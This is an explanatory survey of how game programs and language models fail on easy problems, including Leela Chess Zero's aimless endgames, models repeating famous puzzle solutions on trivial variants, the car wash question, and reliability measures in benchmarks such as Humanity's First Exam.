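In the ring games, KataGo rated its position as winning when it was about to lose. A program can also play badly when it correctly rates its position as winning. Leela Chess Zero (Lc0) is an open-source chess program that learns by self-play and uses the same kind of tree search. Its original training rewarded a win equally whether it took ten more moves or a hundred. In a position where nearly every move wins, all the estimates are close to 1, so they give the program almost no basis for choosing the move that ends the game soonest.

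In *Leela endgame training?*, a post on the chess forum TalkChess, a user complains of Lc0's "completely aimless" play in a basic queen ending with only three pieces left. Another TalkChess post, *Leela (lack of) endgame technique?*, describes Lc0 giving away pieces for nothing in won endgames. It played well and won only when the 50-move rule was about to apply. That rule allows a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move.

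That last detail fits the explanation, because near the 50-move limit a wasted move can turn a win into a draw, so the estimates for good and bad moves differ again. Lc0 then finished the game, so it must have had the skill to do it. These are reports from individual users, though, and the user with the queen ending suspected a fault in how the program used its tables of solved endgames.

A small example shows why search doesn't correct the problem. Suppose a program makes 800 visits to choose among three moves, with α = 1 in the search formula. The third column is the estimated chance of winning, and a ply is one move by one player.

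| Move | Policy head's probability | Chance of winning | Plies left | Visits | Visits with a penalty for length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start a quick checkmate | 10% | 0.999 | 9 | about 80 | about 500 |
| Move the king back and forth | 60% | 0.998 | 80 | about 480 | about 215 |
| Give away a rook | 30% | 0.998 | 100 | about 240 | about 85 |

By the end of the search, the second term of the formula is about 0.035 for each move, 35 times the difference in the chance of winning. The visits therefore follow the policy head's probabilities almost exactly, and the program moves its king. Self-play then trains the policy head to match these visits, so the policy head learns almost nothing about which move is better.

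*On the Road to Perfection?* (2021) describes how Lc0's developers addressed this by adding a moves-left head, an output that predicts the number of plies remaining in the game. The last column of the table uses a simplified version that subtracts 0.001 from the chance of winning for every ply left. The quick checkmate now scores 0.990, compared with 0.918 for moving the king and 0.898 for giving away the rook, and receives most of the visits.

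Replying to a question on the project's mailing list, *Does someone have any ideas how to improve the endgame play?* (2020), Dietrich Kappe mentions this output and two alternatives: handing over to a conventional chess program late in the game, or adding a small bonus for moves such as advancing a pawn. He also points out that Lc0's endgame results were already good and that only the "aesthetics" were poor. An aimless win is therefore not a failure by the measure used for the other failures, the chance of success. It becomes one if the task is to win efficiently, or if the delay gives the program time to make a real mistake.

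Too strong a preference for short games can also cause mistakes. With the penalty in the example, a risky move with a 0.95 chance of winning in 20 plies would score 0.930, while a nearly certain win in 80 plies would score only 0.918. The penalty has to be small enough that it only decides between moves that are equally likely to win.

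## Language models that answer a familiar puzzle instead of the simpler one asked

Beating KataGo took a long search for its weaknesses, but many language models failed when a few characters in a famous puzzle were changed to make the answer obvious. The models could solve the original, but they often answered the new version with all or part of the old solution.

### How familiar wording leads to the old solution

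Famous puzzles appear on many websites, usually followed by the same solution. Training on those pages makes a model very likely to begin that solution after the puzzle's wording.

People retell puzzles with different names, colours and objects, and they make typing mistakes, but the solution usually stays the same. A model therefore predicts its training text well if it gives the usual solution despite small differences in wording. An edit that makes the puzzle trivial is also a small difference in wording. Training probably contains very few examples in which such an edit changes the answer, because people rarely publish a puzzle with the difficulty taken out. Once the model has written the first line of the usual solution, it predicts the next line partly from that one, so it tends to continue a wrong start.

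The puzzle's familiar wording is a shortcut, like the opponent's paddle in Pong. The simplified version keeps this cue, but the cue no longer points to the right answer. This explanation applies only to variants of well-known puzzles, so it doesn't directly cover mistakes on new elementary questions, such as whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash.

### A wrong answer, line by line

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman devised the Linda problem to show that people misjudge probabilities. Malek and colleagues made a trivial version of it.

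| | Original | Trivial version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Description | Linda is a bright, outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about social justice as a student | The same, with an added sentence: she is active in the feminist movement |
| Option A | She is a bank teller | She is a bank teller |
| Option B | She is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement | She is active in the feminist movement |
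| More probable | A | B |

OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from 2024, chose A in the trivial version. Its answer went as follows:

1. It identified the question as a version of the Linda problem.
2. It set out the two options of the "classic form", in which option B combines both descriptions.
3. It stated that A is always correct, because two things together cannot be more probable than one of them alone: P(A and B) ≤ P(A).
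4. It explained why people find this surprising.
5. It concluded that Linda is more probably a bank teller.

This reasoning is correct for the original problem, but the second step mistakenly replaces the new option B with the old one. The rule in the third step applies when one option contains the other, and neither does here. The description states the new option B as a fact, so its probability is 1 and no other option can be more probable.

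Other wrong answers copy the familiar solution less exactly. In one river-crossing puzzle, a boat holds 100 kg, and four people weighing 90, 80, 60 and 40 kg have 20 kg of supplies. Only the two lightest people fit in the boat together, and the shortest plan takes nine crossings. The trivial version raises the limit to 300 kg, so everyone can cross at once with the supplies. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly calculated the total load as 290 kg and noted that this was within the limit. It then wrote that they could not all go together because the boat could only carry 300 kg, and planned five crossings.

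Five is not the answer to the original puzzle either. In the model's plan, the two lightest people cross and one returns, then the two heaviest cross and the other light person returns, and finally the two lightest cross again. The same order of trips solves another famous puzzle, in which four people with different walking speeds must cross a bridge at night with one torch. The model may have recalled a general pattern for crossing puzzles rather than a specific text.

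### The Unpuzzles dataset

Both examples come from Unpuzzles, a set of 97 well-known puzzles and their trivial versions. The writers were asked to choose puzzles that language models readily solve and to make the smallest edit that would leave an obvious answer, preferably one that differed from the original answer.

In one familiar puzzle, 100 people walk past 100 closed lockers. The first person opens every locker, the second closes every second one, the third switches every third one between open and closed, and so on, which leaves ten open. In the trivial version, only the first two people walk past, so 50 lockers stay open. One of Google's Gemini models answered ten to both versions.

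Malek and colleagues tested ten models released in 2024 and early 2025, and four people marked the answers. For 64 of the puzzles, the researchers also made a control that kept the trivial version's logic but changed the setting. For example, a puzzle about chameleons that change colour when they meet became one about football fans who change teams. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the eight models tested on both the trivial puzzles and the controls.

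| Model | Originals (all 97) | Trivial versions (all 97) | Originals (64) | Trivial versions (64) | Same logic, new setting (64) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 87.6 | 74.2 | 73 | 75 | 80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8 | 62.9 | 72 | 55 | 66 |
| o1 | 86.7 | 59.8 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 87.6 | 59.8 | 80 | 67 | 73 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3 | 48.5 | 67 | 55 | 63 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78.4 | 38.1 | 67 | 53 | 70 |
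| Gemma 3 27B | 68.0 | 34.0 | 52 | 41 | 50 |
| GPT-4o | 75.3 | 19.6 | 58 | 33 | 52 |

On the full set, every model did worse on the trivial versions, including the two models missing from the table. The gap ranged from 13 percentage points for o3 to 62 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. These results meet the stricter test of a paradoxical failure, because the models succeeded less often on the easier puzzles. But on the 64 puzzles, o3 did about equally well on both versions.

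The researchers also checked eight models' answers for context corruption, their term for material from the original puzzle appearing in an answer. Depending on the model, 73% to 91% of wrong answers contained it. In the extreme form, "reasoning delirium", a wrong answer repeated the original solution almost exactly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this on 14 of the 97 puzzles, o1 on 22 and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 40.

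Some answers drew on a different puzzle. In one trivial version, a man taking socks from a dark drawer needs only one for each foot, so the answer is two. o1 answered four, the number needed to guarantee a matching pair when the socks come in three colours. In another case, o1 kept a famous riddle's answer of three ducks by suggesting that the chicken in the new version was a duck nicknamed "Chicken".

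Models can also give a correct answer that includes material recalled from the familiar puzzle. The trivial chameleon puzzle starts with equal numbers of purple and yellow chameleons, which can pair off and all turn maroon. o1 correctly answered that all the chameleons could end up the same colour, but it adapted the original puzzle's proof, which can rule out a final colour but can't show how to reach one. Each model gave between two and 13 correct answers that contained such material, so accuracy alone doesn't measure how often recall interfered.

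Moving the logic to a new setting raised scores by an average of 11 points across the nine models in the control, but most still did worse than on the original puzzles. o1 recovered only nine of the 27 points it had lost. The rest of o1's loss may have occurred because the puzzles still resembled the originals in the new setting, or because the model made ordinary mistakes.

### How the selection of puzzles affects the scores

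The writers kept an edit only if large models still got the puzzle wrong by giving the old answer or using the old solution. Otherwise, they tried again. The scores are therefore a poor guide to how often models fail on trivial puzzles in general.

Suppose a model fails on one in five trivial edits and always gives the same answer to the same question. If the writers test edits on this model and keep only the failures, it will score zero on the finished set. Those failures are real, but the score leaves out the four in five edits that the model got right. The writers also looked for original puzzles that models already knew, which raised scores on the originals. Both choices exaggerate the gap between scores on the original and edited puzzles.

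Selection also makes models harder to compare. A model the writers used for checking is at a disadvantage, and a later model with different weaknesses may score higher without being more reliable. This could partly explain Gemini 1.5 Pro's very low score of 17.5%.

The control has a selection problem too. A model rewrote each trivial puzzle in a new setting, and the researchers kept the result only if the same model could solve it. This favours rewritten puzzles that are easy for models, so the measured improvement in the new setting is probably too large as well. In a fairer experiment, researchers would write both sets without using any model and keep every valid puzzle.

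### Easier and merely different variants in Phantom Recall

In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) tested eleven models on 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles. The best models were nearly perfect on the originals. On the variants, OpenAI's o3 scored 59.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 54.4% and GPT-4o 29.5%. The five smaller open models scored between 22.1% and 49.7%.

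These scores combine two kinds of variant, and the paper does not count how many there are of each.

| Puzzle | Change | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three ants on the corners of a triangle | All walk clockwise instead of choosing a direction at random | Easier: they cannot collide head-on |
| Measuring four litres with jugs | One jug already holds four litres | Easier: no pouring needed |
| A dog that crosses a river without wetting its fur | The day is hot, which makes a frozen river unlikely | Different: the intended answer is that the dog is bald |
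| Choosing the safest of three deadly rooms | The lions in one room have gone three days without food, not three years | Different: the lions are probably still alive, and no room is clearly safe |

The first two changes remove a step, as revealing cells does in a Sudoku. The dog puzzle still requires an unusual idea, so a wrong answer to it is not evidence of failure on an easier problem. Not all the easier variants are clearly worded, either. In the ant puzzle, the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", an odd phrase that one model explicitly read as picking a direction at random. That reading is reasonable and leads to the original puzzle's answer of 3/4 instead of 0, so this error is weak evidence that the model recalled the original answer.

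Mukhopadhyay and colleagues then changed the prompt to instruct the model to read the problem twice, list the given information, solve the problem step by step and check the answer against the question. They also banned memorized solutions and unstated assumptions, and allowed the model to reply that information was missing. Accuracy rose for all five open models, with gains ranging from 4.7 points for Llama (30.9% to 35.6%) to 10.1 points for InternLM (26.8% to 36.9%).

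The best of these models still failed on more than 40% of the variants. The prompt combined so many instructions that the gain can't be credited to the ban on memorized solutions. Working more carefully could also have helped with the variants that were different but no easier.

### People and 2026 models on altered riddles

*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) tested the newest models in these experiments, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, along with six others. It used 30 riddles from the internet, with a few words changed in each so that a literal reading gave the answer.

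One riddle asks how a cowboy could ride into town on Sunday, stay one night and ride out on Sunday. The answer is that the horse's name is Sunday. In the altered version, the cowboy rides out on Monday, so the answer needs no trick. Each model answered all 60 questions ten times, and 100 people each answered three original and three altered riddles.

Fascendini and colleagues also tested whether the models had memorized the riddles. They gave each model the first 40% of a riddle's words and asked it to continue the exact text. The last column of the table gives the share of riddles that each model completed almost word for word.

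| | Genuine riddles correct | Altered riddles correct | Riddles recalled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 43% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5% | 50.7% | 3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4% | 50.4% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3% | 47.0% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 46.1% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0% | 39.3% | 30% |
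| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 43% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% | – |

The altered riddles were much easier than the originals for people but harder for every model. Of the models' wrong answers to altered riddles, 90.8% involved looking for a trick.

The memorization test provides some of the most direct evidence that recall is a cause of these failures. The better a model could reproduce a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely it was to solve the altered version, though both effects were moderate. An increase of one standard deviation in how closely the model reproduced the text multiplied the odds of success by 1.43 on the genuine riddle and by 0.76 on the altered one. If the chance of success was 50%, this increase would raise it to about 59% on the genuine riddle or lower it to about 43% on the altered one.

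A model that has memorized a riddle can still answer an altered version correctly. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each recalled 43% of the riddles, but Gemini answered 86.0% of the altered versions correctly and Claude only 34.6%. Gemini rarely looked for a trick in the altered riddles. The published results don't explain the difference, which could come from training on similar trick questions or from a more general improvement.

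The comparison with people is uneven because the researchers excluded human answers to riddles that the person already knew, while the models had learned many of the riddles well. People who know a riddle by heart might also give its original answer to the altered version, since even human experts can get stuck on a familiar method. A better comparison would be to teach people the original riddles before testing them on the altered versions.

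Some of the altered riddles also have flaws. One original riddle asks the reader to spell "that" without any R's, and the trick is to spell the word "that". The altered version asks for it without any T's, but the supposedly literal answer still depends on spelling the word "that". A few such items can't account for a score as low as 34.6%, though they might explain some of Gemini's remaining errors.

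These results cover models from early 2026 and before. All three companies have since released stronger models, which may do much better. The tested models might also do better in ordinary use, because the prompt asked for a single answer with a one-sentence explanation and, according to the paper, no model used extended reasoning.

### Whether the models are correcting a misquotation

A person who asks about a famous puzzle and gets one detail wrong probably wants the famous answer. Suppose that 2% of people who type a puzzle change its answer by accident and 0.5% change it deliberately. The chance that an altered puzzle is a misquotation is then

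0.02 / (0.02 + 0.005) = 80%.

If most people who enter an altered puzzle meant to enter the original, a model that answers the original gives them what they want. This objection to counting the answer as a failure is strongest for edits that look like slips, such as 300 kg in place of 100 kg. But a helpful answer would mention the change, and many of the wrong answers don't. The control in Unpuzzles, which puts the puzzle in a new setting, can't show whether models were repeating an old solution or correcting a supposed mistake. Models should do better on the control in either case, because a puzzle in a new setting no longer looks like a misquotation.

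The objection can be tested by telling the model that the wording is correct. *Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) did so using 158 pairs of written problems in Chinese. In one original problem, two cars drive towards each other and the question is when they will meet. In the altered version, they drive apart, so they never meet. When the prompt didn't vouch for the wording, the models' average score was 52 points lower on the altered problems than on the originals. The researchers then added an instruction saying that the problems were correct and that the model should follow their literal meaning.

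The instruction raised the average score on the altered problems by only five points, about a tenth of the gap. It should have removed most of the gap if the models had been correcting misquotations. OpenAI's o1 rose from 29.9% to 41.0% and DeepSeek R1 from 22.7% to 26.3%, while Tencent's Hunyuan Turbo-S fell slightly. The instruction also lowered Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the original problems from 81.9% to 44.4%. Yan and colleagues found that models often became too strict about wording, for example by disputing the definition of a "fair" game.

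The instruction was an imperfect test because about a fifth of the altered problems had no solution, and telling a model that the problem is correct could suggest that a solution exists. But scores on those problems also rose with the instruction, so this can't explain why the overall gain was so small.

Prompts with solved examples worked better. Adding the original problem and its solution to the instruction raised scores on the altered problems by an average of 12.5 points across nine representative models. Giving the models five other altered problems with solutions, but no instruction, raised scores by 10.3 points. Even with the best of these prompts, o1 solved only 49.4% of the altered problems.

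The models were from early 2025, and not all of the altered problems were easier than the originals. The results are still good evidence that misquotation explained only a small part of these models' errors. They don't show how Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4 would respond to the same warning.

In two examples from *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025), the models' reasoning attributed a deliberate change in a puzzle to a mistake by the user, though hardly any human reader would. The first was a version of the Fibonacci puzzle, which asks how fast a population of rabbits grows. The starting pair was "permanently infertile", so the number never changes, but a reasoning model treated the pair as temporarily infertile and calculated the usual growth. In the second, the prompt stated outright that the question was not a Tower of Hanoi problem, and the model dismissed this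 as a typo and used the Tower of Hanoi solution.

A related failure occurs in medicine, even without a famous text to recall. *MedEinst* (2026) tests models on cases in which subtle evidence contradicts the obvious diagnosis. Gemini 2.5 Pro was very accurate on ordinary cases but gave the contradicted diagnosis at a rate of 60.9% on the altered ones. The altered cases are not easier, so this is evidence about models' tendency to give familiar answers, not about failure on simple inputs.

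Fascendini and colleagues consider a similar objection, that looking for a trick is rational if nearly every riddle in training had one. They reply that the models still fail to check whether a given question needs one. This describes the error fairly, but training probably gave the models little reason to check.

### Whether longer reasoning helps

Extended reasoning gives a model more chances to notice the edit, but also more chances to return to the old solution. In Unpuzzles, the four highest-scoring models on the full set of trivial versions were all reasoning models. In Phantom Recall, o3 solved 48 variants that GPT-4o failed, and GPT-4o solved three that o3 failed. However, these comparisons are between different models, and the reasoning models were mostly newer.

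Yan and colleagues found little difference between the same model's scores with and without long reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 25.1% of the altered problems with long reasoning and 26.8% without it. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 23.8% with it and 21.4% without.

Jang and colleagues tried to distinguish models that missed a change to a problem from models that noticed the change but overrode it. They had another language model read the first 15 paragraphs of each answer and judge whether they reflected the new conditions, then measured accuracy only on the answers that passed. The test used competition mathematics problems with added conditions, which did not necessarily make them easier than the originals.

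On one set of 34 problems, the reasoning model QwQ-32B took account of the new conditions in 81.8% of its answers, compared with 75.6% for the ordinary Qwen model it was paired with. Of those answers, QwQ got 49.2% right and the ordinary model 59.1%. This suggests that QwQ more often understood the new conditions and then abandoned them, although the set is small and the uncertainty ranges overlap.

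The same study compared each paragraph of an answer with the solutions to the original and altered problems. In the reasoning models' wrong answers, later paragraphs tended to resemble the original solution more closely. This fits the idea that each recalled line makes the next one more likely. The Sudoku network that moved away from a correct answer behaved similarly, except that these models had usually not reached a correct answer first.

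This evidence doesn't show how much reasoning helps 2026 models. Repeating the altered riddles with extended reasoning on, and with a warning that the wording is exact, would show whether Claude Opus 4.6 scored low because it answered too quickly or because of something that more time doesn't fix.

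## Elementary questions that language models answer inconsistently

The car wash question began as a post on the social network Mastodon in early 2026. The poster wanted to wash a car and asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. ChatGPT, Claude, Mistral and Perplexity all recommended walking, which would leave the car at home (Jo, 2026, *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*). The question had no well-known original whose answer the models could repeat, unlike a famous puzzle with a few words changed.

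### Why a short distance leads to the wrong answer

For most errands, distance is a good guide to whether to walk. Someone going to a bakery 50 metres away only has to get themselves there. At a car wash, they also need the car, but people leave this unsaid because every driver knows it. A model that has learned to use the stated distance as a shortcut, recommending walking whenever it is short, will be right about almost every destination in its training data, since questions in which the vehicle itself needs to travel are probably rare.

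The wrong answers fit this explanation. Jo asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 a 100-metre version of the question 20 times under each of six sets of instructions and got 58 wrong answers. In about 70% of them, the model treated the question as one about distance. In another 20% or so, it also gave reasons such as saving fuel. In the rest, it mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash but still recommended walking, and in one of these it suggested driving the car through the wash bay on arrival.

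The model had the knowledge it needed. With no instructions it was wrong all 20 times, but when Jo replied by asking how the car would get washed if the user walked, it corrected itself 95% of the time. Jo acknowledges that this reply nearly gives away the answer, so the corrections show only that the model can use this knowledge once someone points to it.

### A template that worked alone and failed in a longer prompt

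STAR (situation, task, action, result) is a format that job applicants use to structure interview answers. Jo put it in the system prompt, the developer's instructions that come before the user's message, so that the model would work through the four steps in order. Less than two weeks later, Jo's follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), tested the same template on Claude Sonnet 4.6, alone and inside the system prompt of InterviewMate, a program that coaches people during job interviews.

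| System prompt | Claude model | Answers that recommended driving |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 20 |
| Role of expert adviser | Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 20 |
| Role and facts about the user and car | Sonnet 4.5 | 6 of 20 |
| Role and STAR | Sonnet 4.5 | 17 of 20 |
| Role, STAR and facts | Sonnet 4.5 | 19 of 20 |
| Role, STAR, facts and further background | Sonnet 4.5 | 20 of 20 |
| Role and STAR | Sonnet 4.6 | 20 of 20, then 100 of 100 |
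| InterviewMate prompt with STAR, first user profile | Sonnet 4.6 | 0 of 20 |
| InterviewMate prompt with STAR, second user profile | Sonnet 4.6 | 6 of 20 |

In the first study, the template helped much more than extra facts did. When told, among other facts, that the user was at home and had a Honda Civic in the driveway, the model still usually recommended walking. With the STAR template, all 17 right answers made the car the subject of the task, while the three wrong ones made the person the subject. A model that has just written that the car must get to the car wash is much more likely to recommend driving. The scores of 17, 19 and 20 are too close together to show that additional facts and background helped once the model had the template.

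The follow-up shows that such a gain can easily disappear. InterviewMate's prompt had grown to more than 60 lines, including instructions such as "Lead with specifics". Jo thinks these instructions made the model state its conclusion before its reasoning could affect it. One answer began "Short answer: Walk." and then went through the STAR steps, correctly noting that the car had to be there.

That answer was unusual, however. A search found that none of the 20 answers with the first profile mentioned that the car must be at the car wash, and seven of the 20 with the second did. Committing too early can explain the other answers only if the early conclusion also influenced the reasoning that followed. The long prompt differed in other ways too. It cast the model as a candidate in a job interview, an odd setting for a question about washing a car. The candidate's background may also have mattered,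 since a difference as large as 0 against 6 out of 20 would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. To isolate the effect of stating the conclusion early, Jo would have had to remove only the instructions that favour doing so.

Sonnet 4.6's perfect score also lacks a baseline. Jo never asked it the question without STAR, so it may have needed the template less than Sonnet 4.5 did. The results cover only one question and two models from one company, so they support the claim that a correct answer can depend on irrelevant instructions more strongly than the claim that STAR is a good general remedy.

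### Misleading numbers in other everyday tasks

Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, tested whether the same thing happens with other tasks. They use the term salience bias for a model's tendency to work with the conspicuous details of a request, especially numbers, and overlook an unstated condition for the task to succeed. Their benchmark, SaliTrap, contains 1,145 requests that cannot work, surrounded by figures that invite a calculation. The impossibilities are of four kinds:

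- a tool that lacks something it needs, such as a slotted spoon for carrying water
- a setting that prevents the tool from working, such as a lighter 50 metres under water
- an impossible order of events or bodily ability, such as buying umbrellas today to prevent yesterday's rain
- a lookalike that the rules don't accept, such as a photograph of banknotes offered as payment

A model avoids the trap if it points out the problem and doesn't then give a plan or a number that assumes the task is possible. The table gives results for six of the 12 models, as percentages of all requests. A few answers fell into other categories.

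| Model | Avoided the trap | Recognized the problem but complied | Never raised the problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.8 | 13.5 | 31.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.5 | 21.7 | 32.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27.7 | 22.9 | 49.4 |
| GLM-5.1 | 27.1 | 44.0 | 28.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 23.8 | 16.1 | 59.7 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 8.8 | 23.8 | 59.0 |

GLM-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 both overlooked the problem in about 30% of requests, but when they noticed it, GLM-5.1 went ahead with the sum more often. Some of those answers may deserve better scores, because a user might be content with a warning followed by the requested sum.

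Models tended to do worse on requests that contained more numbers, which supports the idea that numbers lead them to calculate. Wu and colleagues also argue that salience bias suppresses knowledge the models have. They took requests where a model had complied despite recognizing the problem, removed the task, and found that the model could often state the relevant fact. But in those cases the model had already shown that it knew something was wrong. Requests where the model never raised the problem would be a stronger test, because there it may lack the knowledge.

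The scores are weak evidence of how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use, because Wu and colleagues kept requests that a strong reasoning model had failed. When that model spotted a trap too easily, they had the request rewritten to hide the trap better. The newest models in the study, from the first half of 2026, also have successors now.

### Equal difficulty, opposite results

Requests about spoons and lighters differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell why a model passes one and fails another. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, avoided this difficulty by changing only the numbers in a single question. They named it the Alice in Wonderland problem: if Alice has N brothers and M sisters, how many sisters does her brother have? The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister.

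The researchers wrote four versions of the question with different numbers, none larger than seven, and gave each one to every model at least 30 times. GPT-4 answered each version 60 times per prompt. It was almost never right on the third version and almost always right on the fourth. If its chance of answering correctly had been 50% on both, scores below 30% or above 70% would have been very unlikely, so luck does not explain the difference. The pattern was the same whether the prompt encouraged careful thinking or allowed only a number as the answer.

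Three control problems tested the skills the question requires. They begin the same way and change only what the model has to work out.

| Quantity to work out | Answer | With 3 brothers and 6 sisters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sisters of Alice's brother (the original problem) | M + 1 | 7 |
| Brothers of Alice's sister | N | 3 |
| Alice's siblings | N + M | 9 |
| Girls in the family | M + 1 | 7 |

The models solved every version of the controls without the large swings seen on the original problem. The third control requires the same addition as the original, including counting Alice as a girl. The controls also used numbers that gave the same answers as the original versions, so difficulty with a particular answer can't explain the failures. The controls leave out the step of recognizing that the brother's sisters are all the girls in the family. Nezhurina and colleagues conclude that the models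 could perform every component operation but did not reliably recognize the same structure when the numbers changed.

A model may not have recognized the structure even on a version where it scores high. With four brothers and three sisters, for example, a model that merely copied the number of brothers would get the right answer, four. Testing many pairs of numbers and comparing the model's wrong answers with those that simple wrong rules like this one would give could reveal what the model is doing.

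Alice's brother might have half-sisters, so Nezhurina and colleagues wrote a version about male and female friends, with a sentence added to rule out ambiguity. The results still varied strongly depending on the numbers in the question.

Further training on examples of the problem took Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from zero to strong performance across the versions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better on versions published before its release than on later ones, which suggests that its training data included the older versions. Both results would be expected if success depends on whether the training data covers the problem, and they make a published question a poor test of later models. The reasoning models o1-mini, o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 had higher average scores than ordinary language models, but their scores still varied strongly between equally difficult versions.

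### How to measure reliability

GPT-4 could seem very good or very bad at the sibling problem, depending on which numbers a tester happened to choose, and a single average does not show this variation. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) proposes measures that separate what a model can do at least once from what it does every time.

For a given question, let p be the chance that one answer is right. If k tries are independent, then

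pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ.

If a model answers a question correctly with probability p on each independent try, the chance of at least one right answer in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, and the chance that all k answers are right is pᵏ. Averaged over a set of questions, these give the share solved at least once and the share solved every time. With p = 0.97, four tries almost always include at least one right answer, but all four are right only 88.5% of the time.

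The two measures can distinguish random slips from systematic failures. Suppose that two models each answer 97% of questions correctly on a single try:

| | One try | At least one of four tries right | All four tries right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slips at random on any question | 97% | over 99.99% | 88.5% |
| Always right on 97 questions, always wrong on 3 | 97% | 97% | 97% |

The second model does better on the strict measure, although it can never solve three of the questions. The gap between pass@k and pass^k measures inconsistency, so it is zero for a model whose failures are all systematic. GPT-4 would have a small gap on the sibling problem if each version counted as a separate question, because it was nearly always wrong on one version and nearly always right on another.

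Humanity's First Exam (HFE) groups similar questions into families of four. Each family consists of an original question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic. For family pass^4, a model must answer each of the four questions four times, and Faisal (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that all 16 answers must be right. A model that always fails on one variant therefore counts as unreliable on the whole family. Family pass@4 measures whether the model can solve the family at least once. If one right answer in the family is enough, this test is very lenient, because a model could score 100% while always failing one of the variants.

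### Humanity's First Exam

On 24 November 2026, Google DeepMind released HFE, a set of 544 questions meant to require no expert knowledge. The name refers to Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 questions that do require it. One HFE question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign.

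The 136 families cover 20 basic skills. Thirteen families test whether a model can follow a restriction that goes against its usual way of writing, eight involve manipulating symbols by a rule, and three involve simple arithmetic. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that 79 families include pictures and the other 57 are text only. The models answered each question six times, without a system prompt, web search or the ability to run code.

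Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The top five answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try and scored 100% on family pass@4, but they averaged 85.8% on family pass^4.

| Model | Families with every answer right |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 73.7% |
| Weakest of the 18 models | 18.6% |

The best current models are therefore very accurate on these questions but not completely reliable. On a single try they do better than the human raters, who averaged 90.8%. There is no human score for getting all 16 answers right, and people would make mistakes too. The raters also helped choose the questions, because HFE kept an original question only if at least three of four raters answered it correctly.

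With only 136 families, small differences between models mean little. The choice of families alone makes Astra's score uncertain by four or five percentage points in either direction, though its lead over Claude Fable 5.2 is much larger than that.

### Are the remaining errors random?

GPT-6.2 Astra would be much less reliable if its errors were random slips. It answered 97.8% of questions correctly on a single try. With errors spread evenly over all the questions, it would have got all 16 answers right in only 0.978¹⁶ = 70% of families, but it did so in 92.4%. The same is true of the top five as a group. Their single-try accuracy of 96% to 98% would give between 52% and 72% if errors were random, and their lowest score was 80.5%.

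The errors must be concentrated in a few families. If all of Astra's wrong answers were in the 7.6% of families that it failed, it got about 29% of the answers in those families wrong (2.2 / 7.6). That is far too many to be occasional slips, but far fewer than if it could not do the task at all. Astra may nearly always fail on one of the four variants, as GPT-4 did with one set of numbers in the sibling problem, or it may sometimes fail on each of them. The family score alone can't distinguish these patterns, but scores for the separate questions could, because only the second pattern would produce a wide gap between pass@4 and pass^4 on each question.

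Errors on elementary questions matter for agents that carry out many steps without supervision. Rojas notes that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy can fail most tasks that have many steps. If errors were independent, an agent with 97% accuracy per step would fail just over half of 23-step tasks. But if errors are concentrated in one kind of step, an agent may complete hundreds of familiar steps and then fail repeatedly on that kind. Retrying can correct a random error, but it doesn't help when the model always gets a question wrong.

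### How the questions were chosen

Between May and June 2026, Kelly and colleagues tested each candidate question for HFE four times on each of five models: OpenAI's GPT-5.5, two versions of Google's Gemini 3.1 (Pro and Flash-Lite) and two of Anthropic's Claude models (Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7). They kept a question only if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong, so HFE is not a sample of ordinary easy questions. Each question also had to be easy to explain, solvable with common sense, and surprising for an advanced model to fail.

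Suppose all five models answer a typical easy question correctly 99% of the time. The chance of at least one error in 20 answers is then 1 − 0.99²⁰ = 18%, so the filter discards 82% of such questions. But it keeps a question at least 94% of the time if even one model gets that question wrong half the time. A model's error rate on HFE is therefore likely to be well above its error rate on the easy questions people ordinarily ask.

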